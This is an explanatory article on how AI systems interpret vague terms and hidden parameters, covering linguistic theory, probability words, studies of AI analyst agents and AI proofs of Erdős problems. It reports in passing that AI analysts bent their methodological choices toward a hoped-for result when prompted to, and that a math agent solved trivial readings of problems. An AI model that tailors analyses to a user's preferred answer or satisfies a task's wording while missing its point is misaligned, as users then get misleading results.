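# How AI systems should handle vague terms and unstated parameters in the tasks they are given

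## What a vague term leaves out of a task

People give AI systems tasks in ordinary language, which leaves many values unstated. A user may ask a system to delete the large files on a shared drive, or to summarise recent research on a drug, without specifying how big a file must be to count as large or how new research must be to count as recent. A human assistant would fill such gaps from experience, or ask. An AI system faces the same choice, and the value it picks can change the result completely.

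A wrong value does more harm when the system is an agent, meaning a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as search, files or a code interpreter. A chatbot that misjudges "large" gives the user a poor list of files, which the user can ignore, but an agent told to delete the large files will have deleted the wrong ones. Similar gaps occur in mathematics. In Erdős Problem 728, a question in number theory, the significance of an AI system's proof depended on the phrase "sufficiently small" and on a missing condition.

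A hidden parameter is a value, condition or standard of comparison that a task needs but does not state. The size in the first request and the date in the second are both hidden parameters. A task can have hidden parameters for several reasons, of which vagueness is the most familiar.

### Vagueness, ambiguity, missing arguments and unstated scope

A vague term has no sharp boundary, so some cases, called borderline cases, neither clearly fall under it nor clearly fall outside it. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, compares two sentences. "Mary has 11 siblings" is precise, because anyone can check it by counting Mary's siblings. "Mary has many siblings" can remain unclear even after the count. A man who is 180 cm tall is a borderline case of "tall", and a 1-gigabyte file on an office drive may be a borderline case of "large".

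Borderline cases give rise to the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap. If ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, then by repeated removal a single grain must also make a heap, which is false. The same argument applies to file sizes, where removing one byte at a time leads to the conclusion that an empty file is large. A script that deletes large files still needs a cutoff such as "size greater than 1 GB", even though that cutoff may separate two files that no user would treat differently.

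An ambiguous expression has several distinct meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the examples of "bat", which is ambiguous without being vague, and "bald", which looks vague without being ambiguous. Sentence structure can also create ambiguity. "Email the customers with the new price list" may mean that the list goes out with the email, or that only customers who already have the list should get one. Égré distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness by how far apart the readings are. "Taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" are close readings of "tall", while the animal and the baseball bat are unrelated. A report on the wrong kind of bat is therefore easy to spot, but a list of large files with a 500-megabyte cutoff looks much like one with a 1-gigabyte cutoff.

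Other expressions leave out something needed to complete their meaning. "Make the website fast enough" leaves out what the website must be fast enough for. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a thesis on the questions people ask language models, takes several examples of such missing arguments from the linguist Robyn Carston, including "Paracetamol is better" (than what?) and "He is too young" (for what?). Missing arguments are not always distinct from vagueness. Huang notes that what is missing from "too young" may simply be the standard that a vague word needs.

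Scope is the set of things a statement covers, and speakers rarely spell it out. "Notify all users of the outage" may refer to every account in the database or only to those in the region where the service failed. Huang's example is "There is nothing on television tonight", which can mean that there are no programmes or that none interests the speaker.

Any of these can occur in a task that is clear in its setting. A task is underspecified when its wording and context together allow several readings that lead to different results. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses a similar test for agents, calling a query underspecified when it and the available context do not single out the sequence of actions the user intends. By that test, "delete the large files" is specific enough if the company's storage policy defines a large file,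 or if the folder holds three enormous videos and a few pages of text.

A task can also be underspecified when every word in it is clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says they will visit "one of my sisters" has used no ambiguous phrase. But a travel agent could not book the ticket without knowing which sister. Researchers also describe a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask for confirmation, and in their example it pays.

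### Larger than what: the threshold account

Semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies meaning, has a simple account of words such as "tall" and "large". In the version that Kennedy, in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, sets out, "tall" expresses a relation between a thing and a degree of height:

x is tall to degree d if the height of x is at least d.

Other words in the sentence often supply d, as in "six feet tall" or "taller than Lee", where d comes from Lee's height. In "Kim is tall", no word supplies d, so its value has to come from the context. That value is the threshold, t, at which the term starts to apply. "Large" then means "larger than t", and a request to delete the large files is a request to delete the files larger than t, with t unspecified.

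The account explains why comparisons cause so little trouble. In Kennedy's example, Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm. "Kim is taller than Lee" sounds fine, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" sounds wrong. Similarly, an agent can sort files by size, or find the ten largest, without a threshold for "large".

Quantity words also differ in how much they specify. Emerson (2020), in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them*, contrasts "most", which has an exact condition (more than half), with "many", which on the classical account requires a large share but leaves open how large. An agent can therefore carry out "merge the change if most reviewers approve" as written, once it knows who the reviewers are. Some adjectives also have a fixed threshold. Kennedy's examples include "empty", "straight" and "bent", where an end of the scale sets the threshold. An empty folder, for example,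 holds nothing. But people use even these words loosely, and a folder's owner may still consider it empty if it contains one hidden system file.

Context can supply a number that nobody has mentioned, partly because people pick up standards from the way others use a word. Barker (2002), in *The Dynamics of Vagueness*, considers the sentence "Feynman is tall" in two situations. In the first, everyone knows that the standard for tallness is 180 cm, and Feynman's height might be 183, 181, 179 or 177 cm. A listener who accepts the sentence rules out 179 and 177. In the second, everyone can see that Feynman is 181 cm tall, but a visitor doesn't know whether the local standard is 184, 182, 180 or 178 cm. Accepting the sentence now rules out 184 and 182, so the visitor learns about the standard, t, rather than about Feynman. An agent could likewise conclude from a remark such as "that 3-gigabyte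 video is large" that t is no higher than 3 gigabytes, though the remark sets no lower limit.

A single number is too simple to specify some vague words. Égré points out that "good" and "intelligent" leave open which qualities count and how to weigh them. Huang reproduces a request from a dataset of tasks for agents, "Find the best tools for online video conferencing", along with the notes on what it lacks: the criteria for "best", the intended use and the preferred platforms. All of these are hidden parameters, and the criteria for "best" include several.

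Philosophers disagree about whether the threshold t exists before anyone chooses it. Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that "tall" has an exact boundary that speakers cannot know. Égré calls this view controversial and prefers an account that combines open meaning with imperfect knowledge. The dispute makes little difference to an agent asked to delete large files, because on either view the wording does not give the number, and studying the word "large" more closely will not reveal it.

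### "Sufficiently small" in mathematics

Mathematicians use a phrase that sounds vague and is not. "P holds for all sufficiently small ε" means:

there is an ε₀ > 0 such that P holds for every ε with 0 < ε < ε₀.

For instance, ε² < ε for all sufficiently small ε, because the inequality holds whenever 0 < ε < ε₀ with ε₀ = 1. The phrase has no borderline cases, since a suitable ε₀ either exists or does not. Nobody has to agree on a standard of smallness, because any smaller positive ε₀ also works. "Arbitrarily small" requires only that P hold for some ε below every positive bound. The inequality sin(1/ε) > 0 holds for arbitrarily small ε, but not for all sufficiently small ε, because it also fails at values of ε arbitrarily close to zero.

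The phrase does hide a parameter: ε₀, together with what ε₀ may depend on. With a single variable the dependence causes no trouble. With two variables it can decide whether a statement is true. Take the claim

for ε sufficiently small, εn < 1,

where n is a positive whole number.

Suppose first that ε₀ may depend on n. Then the claim is true, because ε₀ = 1/n works: every positive ε below 1/n gives εn < 1. This ε₀ is 0.0005 for n = 2,000 and smaller for larger n.

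Suppose instead that the same ε₀ must work for every n. The claim is then false, because for any ε₀, choosing ε = ε₀/2 and n ≥ 2/ε₀ makes the product at least 1. For example, if ε₀ = 0.001, then ε = 0.0005 is sufficiently small, but n = 3,000 gives a product of 1.5.

In symbols the two readings differ only in the order of the opening phrases:

- ε₀ may depend on n: ∀n ∃ε₀ > 0 ∀ε (0 < ε < ε₀ ⇒ εn < 1)
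- one ε₀ for every n: ∃ε₀ > 0 ∀n ∀ε (0 < ε < ε₀ ⇒ εn < 1)

The English wording fits both readings. Linguists find the same ambiguity in everyday sentences such as Huang's example, "Every prize was won by some student", where each prize may have gone to a different student or one student may have won them all. A careful author removes the ambiguity by writing ε₀(n), or by adding that the bound holds "uniformly in n". Otherwise the reader has to work out from the purpose of the statement which quantities stay fixed while others vary.

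Outside mathematics, "sufficiently small" usually leaves out what something must be small enough for. A user who wants photos compressed until they are sufficiently small has some purpose in mind, perhaps emailing them within an attachment size limit, and proving that a small enough size exists wouldn't help with that.

### Why people leave values out

The simplest reason people leave details out of a request is to save effort. Huang, drawing on earlier work in linguistics, describes underspecification as a feature of efficient communication, because people who share a setting, a history and general knowledge can skip what the listener will fill in. Language models have only part of that common ground, such as the date, a rough location or earlier messages. When Huang asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct "When did we become a unified country?", it took "we" to mean the United States. The question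 would have needed no further detail between people from the same country.

A speaker may also not know the exact value. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, imagine a party guest who is certain that between 40 and 100 people came, thinks 70 is the most likely number, and is 80% confident that the number was between 60 and 80. "Between 40 and 100" is safe but gives the listener little information, while "between 60 and 80" is false if 85 people came. "Around 70" rules out neither 55 nor 85 and still conveys which value the guest finds most likely. So a vague phrase can convey information that a sharp interval loses. An agent that turns a budget of "around 2,000 euros" into a filter from 1,800 to 2,200 loses some of that information, because the filter treats 1,800 and 2,000 as equally good and excludes an excellent offer at 2,210.

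Sometimes a speaker knows the exact figure but uses a vague term because they expect the figure to be useless to the listener. Égré and colleagues borrow the example of a runner who could report a steeplechase time of 11 minutes 12 seconds but claims to be very fast when talking to someone who knows nothing about racing times.

Another reason people give vague instructions is to delegate. A manager who asks for "a reasonable sample size" may want the analyst to choose the number, since the analyst knows more about sampling. Vague wording also leaves room for unforeseen circumstances.

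These reasons for leaving something unspecified affect whether there is an intended value to find. A user who was saving effort has a value in mind, or something close to one, but a user who was delegating the choice or did not know what to specify may have none. The intended reading of a task is therefore the interpretation that the user had in mind or would accept on reflection.

### Possible responses

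An agent told to "delete the large files" without a threshold has four options. It can make a silent choice, for example deleting every file over 1 gigabyte and reporting that the job is done. It can make a stated choice, also called disclosure, by doing the same work but telling the user that it counted files over 1 gigabyte as large. It can give several answers side by side, such as a list of the 40 files over 1 gigabyte and a list of the 12 over 5 gigabytes. Or it can ask the user a clarifying question to set the threshold before going on.

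The side-by-side option works better for requests for information than for requests for action, because an agent can't both delete a file and keep it. The agent can still present the alternatives before acting. For the user who wanted payment requests handled, She and colleagues would have the agent list the pending requests and ask what to do with them.

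## How people and models fill in the missing value

A user who calls a file "large" gives no threshold, but a listener can still learn something from the remark. The listener usually knows roughly how big files tend to be and can assume the speaker had a reason for using the word. Lassiter and Goodman (2017) modeled this mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes the listener in this model as working out an item's size and the word's threshold at the same time.

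### Inferring the size and the threshold together

The model has a literal listener who takes words at face value, a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about the speaker. Suppose a file's size and the threshold t are both whole numbers from 1 to 5, with every combination equally likely at the start. "Large" means the size is at least t. The speaker can say "large" or say nothing.

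The literal listener knows t. On hearing "large", this listener gives each of the 6 − t sizes from t to 5 a probability of 1/(6 − t). If the speaker says nothing, every size keeps its starting probability of 1/5.

The speaker knows both the size and t. An option is informative to the extent that it leads the literal listener to the true size, and the speaker chooses each option in proportion to how informative it is. For a file that reaches the threshold,

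P(speaker says "large") = 1/(6 − t) ÷ [1/(6 − t) + 1/5] = 5/(11 − t).

This is 50% when t = 1, because "large" is then true of every file and conveys nothing. It is 83% when t = 5, because the word then identifies the size exactly. For a file below the threshold, "large" would be false, so the speaker says nothing.

The pragmatic listener infers the size from the word without knowing t. For each size, they add up the speaker's probabilities over the thresholds that size reaches. Size 1 reaches only t = 1, for a total of 0.50. Size 2 also reaches t = 2, which adds 0.56 and brings the total to 1.06. The totals for sizes 3, 4 and 5 are 1.68, 2.39 and 3.23. Dividing each total by their sum, 8.86, gives the probabilities in the second row below.

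| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before hearing "large" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability after hearing "large" | 6% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 36% |
| Chance that another file of this size also counts as large | 28% | 53% | 74% | 91% | 100% |

The last row comes from the same calculation, applied to the threshold instead of the size. Its values rise gradually, which is how the model represents borderline cases. For example, the listener is almost undecided about whether a file of size 2 is large. An agent told to delete the large files could delete only those of size 5, or also delete those of size 4, which have a 91% probability of counting as large. The right choice depends on how much harm deleting a file wrongly would do.

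The result also depends on which sizes are common. If 40% of files have size 1, 30% size 2, 15% size 3, 10% size 4 and 5% size 5, the same steps give probabilities of 16, 26, 22, 22 and 14% for the size of a "large" file. The most probable size is now 2 rather than 5. Égré and colleagues point out that the starting probabilities in such models represent what speaker and listener both know. That assumption can fail when the listener is an agent, because the agent can list every file on a drive when the user remembers only a few.

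Hearing "large" shifts the listener's beliefs much less in a simpler version of the model, where the literal listener does not know t and averages over all its values before the speaker chooses what to say. The probabilities for sizes 1 to 5 are then about 11, 17, 21, 24 and 27%. Goodman and Lassiter argued from simulations in 2015 that this version makes the interpretation of such words too weak.

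Égré and colleagues apply a similar joint inference to "around". In their model, the listener infers both the true number and what the speaker observed. With each further round of reasoning about the other person, the listener more strongly favours numbers near the central value. An agent given a budget of "around 2,000 euros" could therefore rank offers by their distance from 2,000.

### Judging "few" and "many"

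In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) measured how people apply quantity words to images. They asked 203 native English speakers to rate 100 statements each, such as "There are many apples in the image", on a slider from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. The 1,089 images showed between 2 and 100 objects of a given kind, and the statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantity word.

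Ratings for "many" and "a lot of" rose with the number of objects, along almost identical curves, while ratings for "few" and "a few" fell. The number of objects mattered most, and the share of the image they filled and their usual size in real life had smaller effects. Yet a statistical model that included all of these, along with differences between participants and between kinds of object, explained only 50.3% of the variation in ratings. People's expectations of a scene may explain some of the rest. Wong and colleagues suggest that nobody would remark on 20 people at a conference, but that 20 toddlers there might count as "many".

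The study also tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Two models from the LLaVA family came closest to people. The probabilities they gave the statements as descriptions of an image correlated with the human ratings at between 0.21 and 0.54, depending on the word. InstructBLIP and Molmo barely distinguished between the quantity words. When Wong and colleagues instead asked the LLaVA models to rate the statements from 0 to 100, most answers fell at the ends of the scale, and the models accepted "some" for any number of objects.

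These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the correlations are a poor guide to current systems. The mismatch between how models use a word and how they judge it is a more lasting concern. If an agent has separated customers with "many" complaints from the rest, its later explanation of "many" may not match the cutoff it applied.

A model that translates a vague quantity into code has to choose a cutoff. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a language model translated sentences into small programs and rendered "only a few" as at most three objects, although its prompt contained no example of the phrase. It was less consistent with "most", even though that word has an exact condition. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more varied, the programs sometimes required more than half of the objects and sometimes more than 80%. If seven out of ten objects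 are red, "most are red" is true under the first reading and false under the second.

### What "likely" means as a number

Researchers have studied probability words for more than half a century, usually by asking people to turn them into percentages. In the responses that *Perception of Probability Words* summarises, the middle half of the answers ranges from 65 to 75% for "likely", from 60 to 75% for "probable", and from 80 to 95% for "highly likely".

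Most of this variation seems to be between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found individuals use a word fairly consistently, so "likely" may always mean at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. Other studies, however, found that a person's reading shifts with context, such as how common the event is. Larger datasets may help separate differences between people from the effects of context. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski describes an online quiz with over 5,000 participants, while the largest open dataset Kucharski could find had little more than a hundred. The resulting dataset, *CAPphrase* (2026), includes phrases that people read very differently, such as "might happen".

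Language models interpret probability words in much the same way as people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and they agreed almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. However, some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50, so the average of 37 describes neither group well.

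The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were also closer to exact opposites, which would add up to 100. People's averages add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. This matters when a model writes for a human reader. Petridis and colleagues note that a medical assistant that calls side effects "unlikely" may be using the word for a higher probability than the patient will infer.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent from one attempt to the next, but moved the models further apart from each other. In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word to match it, and then asked separately for a number to match that word. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

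Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also found that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. They compiled the values people assign to 115 expressions and used them as measures of a model's confidence, so that an answer the model called "likely" received the human value for "likely". These values predicted whether answers were right better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but not for GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their remedy, VOCAL, fits a separate value for each expression and each model, based on how often answers containing the expression are correct. To interpret a model's "likely", a reader therefore needs that model's track record more than the word's usual meaning.

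### Numbers that a convention fixes in advance

Some institutions publish numerical definitions of the vague terms they use. In reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In medicine leaflets in the European Union, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, and a "rare" one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A US intelligence directive defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 5 to 20%.

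Readers follow these scales poorly. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommends an adapted IPCC scale for its own assessments, but its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which the numbers readers assigned to the terms agreed little with the IPCC's table. Showing readers the table helped only slightly. Their numbers were too low for high-probability terms and too high for low-probability terms, and they sometimes reversed the order of the terms.

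The gap is wider still for medicines. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of research on words for medical risks, found that on average people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk, which is at least a hundred times the risk the word stands for on a European leaflet. A patient could refuse a useful drug because of that difference.

An obvious remedy is to put the numbers next to the words. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting the US intelligence scale to 924 people, including one with the range in brackets after each term. Petridis and colleagues cite the study for its finding that readers kept to the official ranges less well for negative terms such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, perhaps because the chance of something not happening is harder to judge.

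An AI system can use a convention to work out what a writer meant, but it should not assume that the reader will understand the word the same way. An agent that summarises a European leaflet should take "rare" as fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, and should give the patient that figure instead of repeating the word. If the same patient mentions having "rare" headaches, the European scale does not apply, because the patient was not using it.

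### Choices that no word marks

A missing value is harder to notice in "trading volume" than in a word such as "large", because "trading volume" looks precise. Yet it can mean either the number of shares traded or their value in dollars. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested how agents handle this kind of ambiguity. They gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) the same ten years of trading records for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each agent worked alone and answered the same six questions about how the market had changed between 2015 and 2024.

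One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year. Both results are correct. The fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so the dollar value of trading could rise while the number of shares traded fell. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers.

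Gao and Xiao call this kind of variation a nonstandard error because it comes from the analysts' choices, not from chance in the data. They measure it by the width of the range that contains the middle half of the results, which the table gives for four of the six questions.

| Quantity | Measure, number of agents and median change per year | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | Dollars (90): +6.1%; shares (60): −4.6% | 10.7 points |
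| Price impact, or how far trades move the price | Impact per trade (84): −13.0%; Amihud ratio (60): −2.8%; Kyle's lambda (6): +3.0% | 10.3 points |
| Market efficiency | Autocorrelation (87): −0.3%; variance ratio (63): −0.05% | 2.4 points |
| Quoted spread | Best asking price minus best bid (150): −6.2% | 0.4 points |

The instructions defined the quoted spread and left the other three quantities open, which explains most of the difference in the last column. The instructions also described the realized spread, a measure of what dealers earn on a trade, but not how to average it over trades, and those results still had a width of 5.3 points.

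Gao and Xiao then tried two ways of bringing the agents' results closer together. In the first, every agent received written feedback from two AI reviewers and could revise its work. 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the overall spread hardly changed. In the second, every agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99% in most cases.

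Much of this convergence looks like copying. Four of the five top reports used impact per trade, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio switched to it. On trading volume, two top reports used shares, two used dollars and one counted trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents using dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 using shares switched to dollars. The overall spread stayed at 10.7 points. Agents weighing the merits of the two measures would probably have moved mostly in one direction.

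Even when AI agents all use the same method, they may be making a choice that people often make differently. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study estimated change over time by fitting a trend line. In the human study it was modelled on, 164 research teams analysed trading in European futures, and 58% of them used relative changes from one period to the next. No agent did so, perhaps because the instructions asked for an average change per year. The agents' narrower range of methods may even be an improvement. Menkveld (2026) compared AI and human analysts on the original task and found that some human estimates were below −100,000%, while the AI estimates had no such extremes because their usual method avoids a bias.

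Which choice seems natural also depends on the model. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The width of the middle half of the estimates fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. Someone who ran only Codex agents would have seen near agreement that volume fell and had little reason to suspect that another reading of "volume" gives growth. The one Codex agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8% a year, close to the Claude agents' figure.

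Specifying the quantity more precisely removes only some of the hidden choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four models on three datasets. They told each AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, but the analysts still had to decide how to clean the data and which other factors to control for. Even among the 3,303 analyses that passed an AI audit, some supported the hypothesis and others did not.

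Bertran and colleagues also varied the wording of the task. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged a search for favourable results than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible, without that encouragement, made only a modest difference. A user who merely reveals which answer they hope for is therefore unlikely to change the outcome much, but one who presses for that answer may get it through choices the request doesn't specify.

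Disagreement between models is an uncertain sign that people would disagree too. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score companies' earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, on thirteen measures. Calls that the models disagreed about more were not followed by more disagreement among financial analysts, heavier trading or larger price swings. This suggests that some of the differences in scores come from the models and not from ambiguity in the text, though the evidence is indirect because forecasts and trading depend on much besides the wording of a call.

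### What a default is good for

A default is the value a system uses when nothing in the task indicates a different one. It works well when most people's interpretations are similar and a small error is harmless. Reading "likely" as 70% will suit many users, and a user who has delegated the choice may be content with any sensible value. Asking these users for a number would waste their time.

A default is much less reliable when several common readings lead to different results. An investor who wants to know how much money flows through SPY needs its trading volume in dollars, but a researcher counting shares needs the number traded. Running more agents would show which measure the model usually picks, but not which of these two people asked. The purpose of the request would show that, and an earlier message might too. If people use such words consistently, a user who once called a 60% chance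 "likely" has given the agent better evidence of what they will mean by it next time than an average across thousands of strangers would.

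## Readings that satisfy the words but miss the task

A vacuous reading is an interpretation that fits the words of a task but makes it trivial or pointless. This is worse than an ordinary misreading. An agent that counts trading volume in shares when the user wanted dollars has still answered a sensible question. Checking the work for errors will not reveal a vacuous reading, because the work may be flawless. The best-documented cases come from mathematics, where a computer can confirm every step of a proof without showing whether the theorem is the one its author intended.

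### The question in Erdős Problem 728

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and in 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. Erdős had worded some of them ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each of these. Problem 728 comes from *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)* (Erdős, Graham and colleagues, 1975).

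Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b = n, then a! b! always divides n!, but it may not if a + b is larger than n. The problem multiplies n! by (a + b − n)! and asks how large the gap a + b − n can be if a! b! is to divide the result. For instance, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give a gap of 2, and the division works because 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440.

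Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* gives a version of the question in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It notes that Bloom's website displayed a simpler, trivial version, because the site set no upper limit on the gap. Without that limit, the question is:

Let ε be sufficiently small and C > 0. Are there integers a, b and n, with a and b both greater than εn, such that a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)! and a + b − n > C log n?

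Here log is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. The question seems to be whether the gap can exceed any given multiple of log n.

Choosing a = n solves the problem in one line. The gap a + b − n is then b, so both sides of the division are n! b!, and one divides the other. For example, when ε = 0.05 and C = 2, the values n = 100, a = 100 and b = 10 work. Both a and b are greater than εn = 5, and the gap of 10 is greater than 2 log 100, which is about 9.2. For larger values of C, a = b = n works because the gap is then n, which exceeds C log n once n is large enough.

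Mathematicians have used two conditions to rule this out. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, which excludes a = n for every n. For example, if ε = 0.05 and n = 100, neither a nor b can exceed 95.

Google DeepMind's version limits the gap instead, requiring a + b to be less than n + C′ log n for a second constant C′. If a = n, then b must be greater than εn and less than C′ log n, which is impossible for large n because n grows much faster than its logarithm. Solutions with a = n can still exist when n is small. With C′ = 3, the limit on the gap at n = 100 is about 13.8, which allows b = 10, but no such solutions remain beyond about n = 350. The limit therefore stops a = n from answering the question only if the question also asks for infinitely many solutions, or for a solution for every choice of C and C′. Google DeepMind's version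 asks for the latter.

### Whether C also had to be small

The wording also left unclear which quantities had to be "sufficiently small". If only ε must be small, the question covers every positive C, including 5 and 5,000. If C must be small too, an answer for tiny values of C is enough.

Earlier results make the second reading unlikely. Sothanaphan describes a problem Erdős set in 1968 about the stricter condition that a! b! divides n!, without the extra factor. The published solutions show that if C is small enough and k is C log m rounded down, then for almost every m the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides (2m choose m), the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. If n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, this means that a! b! divides n!, with a gap of k. Both a and b are close to n/2, so these solutions also satisfy the cap of (1 − ε)n.

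So for small C, even the repaired question already had an answer. Erdős had also proved that under the stricter condition the gap never exceeds a fixed multiple of log n. The extra factor in Problem 728 is therefore needed only when C is large, and Erdős would have had little reason to add it if he meant C to be small. Google DeepMind's version accordingly restricts only ε and allows any positive C.

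### The proofs of 4 and 6 January 2026

On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, of the University of Cambridge, announced an AI proof of Problem 728. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had turned it into a proof in Lean. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports that the argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle repaired.

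According to Sothanaphan, the statement on the website was vague at the time and Erdős's intention was unclear. Nobody could be sure that the version the proof settled was the right one. After discussing the wording, the website's forum participants agreed to treat the proof as a partial result.

Sothanaphan doesn't quote the wording from that day or the version that the first proof settled. The Decoder describes that version as a tightened form of the problem, which suggests that the proof did more than set a = n. In the later Lean proof, the name of a central step ends in "any c". That would fit a first proof that covered only some values of C, though a name is weak evidence.

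On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had settled on. The model answered that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many triples a, b, n such that

- a and b both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n;
- a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!;
- the gap a + b − n lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

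This theorem satisfies both the cap on a and b and the limit on the gap, and it holds for large and small C, so nobody had to decide which repair Erdős would have preferred. Proving a result that holds under every plausible reading is a good way to handle an ambiguous task, when the system can do it.

The proof finds solutions of the form n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, with k close to a fixed multiple of log m. The division then works if (m + k choose k) divides (2m choose m), which can be checked one prime at a time. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides (2m choose m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. In base 5, for example, 8 is written 13, and adding 13 to 13 produces one carry, so (16 choose 8) = 12,870 is divisible by 5 exactly once.

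A good m therefore produces many carries in every relevant base, and no number just above it is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. The proof counts the values between M and 2M that fail either test and shows that, for large M, there are too few to fill the range, so at least one good m remains.

### How much the result was worth

The mathematician Terence Tao called the result a milestone. He said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt, and in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. The AI systems found both proofs, but people judged that the first fell short and decided which question the second should answer. A mistaken belief that a human had also supplied a mathematical idea briefly cast doubt on the AI's autonomy, until Barreto corrected it.

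Tao also noted that Erdős had misstated the problem and that a version in the intended spirit had existed for only a few months. Few people had seen that version, which helps explain why a literature search found no earlier solution. The problem's age is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty.

The mathematics was close to known work. Carl Pomerance had published on the same binomial coefficients, and on 11 January he replied to questions from the forum that modifying an earlier argument should give a similar result. He then wrote up the extension. Variations on the AI proof also solved two related problems, 729 and 401, within days.

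A few weeks earlier, in late 2025, Boris Alexeev had run Aristotle on Problem 124 and had a proof within hours. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, and without it the claim follows from a known result. Nobody seems to have noticed this before Alexeev's run. The proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had published, but that question was easier than the one in the third paper.

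### Seven hundred problems at once

A larger experiment suggests that such cases are common. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on the 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's built-in checker passed 212 of its answers. Mathematicians then judged whether each was correct and, if so, whether it answered the intended problem. They could not give a clear verdict on 12, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

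| Verdict on the other 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a vacuous reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

About four in five of the 63 technically correct answers, then, missed the problem. Of the remaining 13, nine had solutions already in the literature, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the other four would merit a research paper on its own.

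Some of the 50 problems were easy because Erdős or the website had left something out or copied it wrongly. More often, they were easy because Aletheia had not received the explanations on Bloom's website of how it uses certain technical terms, and chose another legitimate meaning. For example, "convolution" can refer to different ways of combining two functions f and g. In additive convolution, the value at 6 is a sum over pairs of numbers that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. A theorem about one kind of convolution may be trivial or meaningless for the other.

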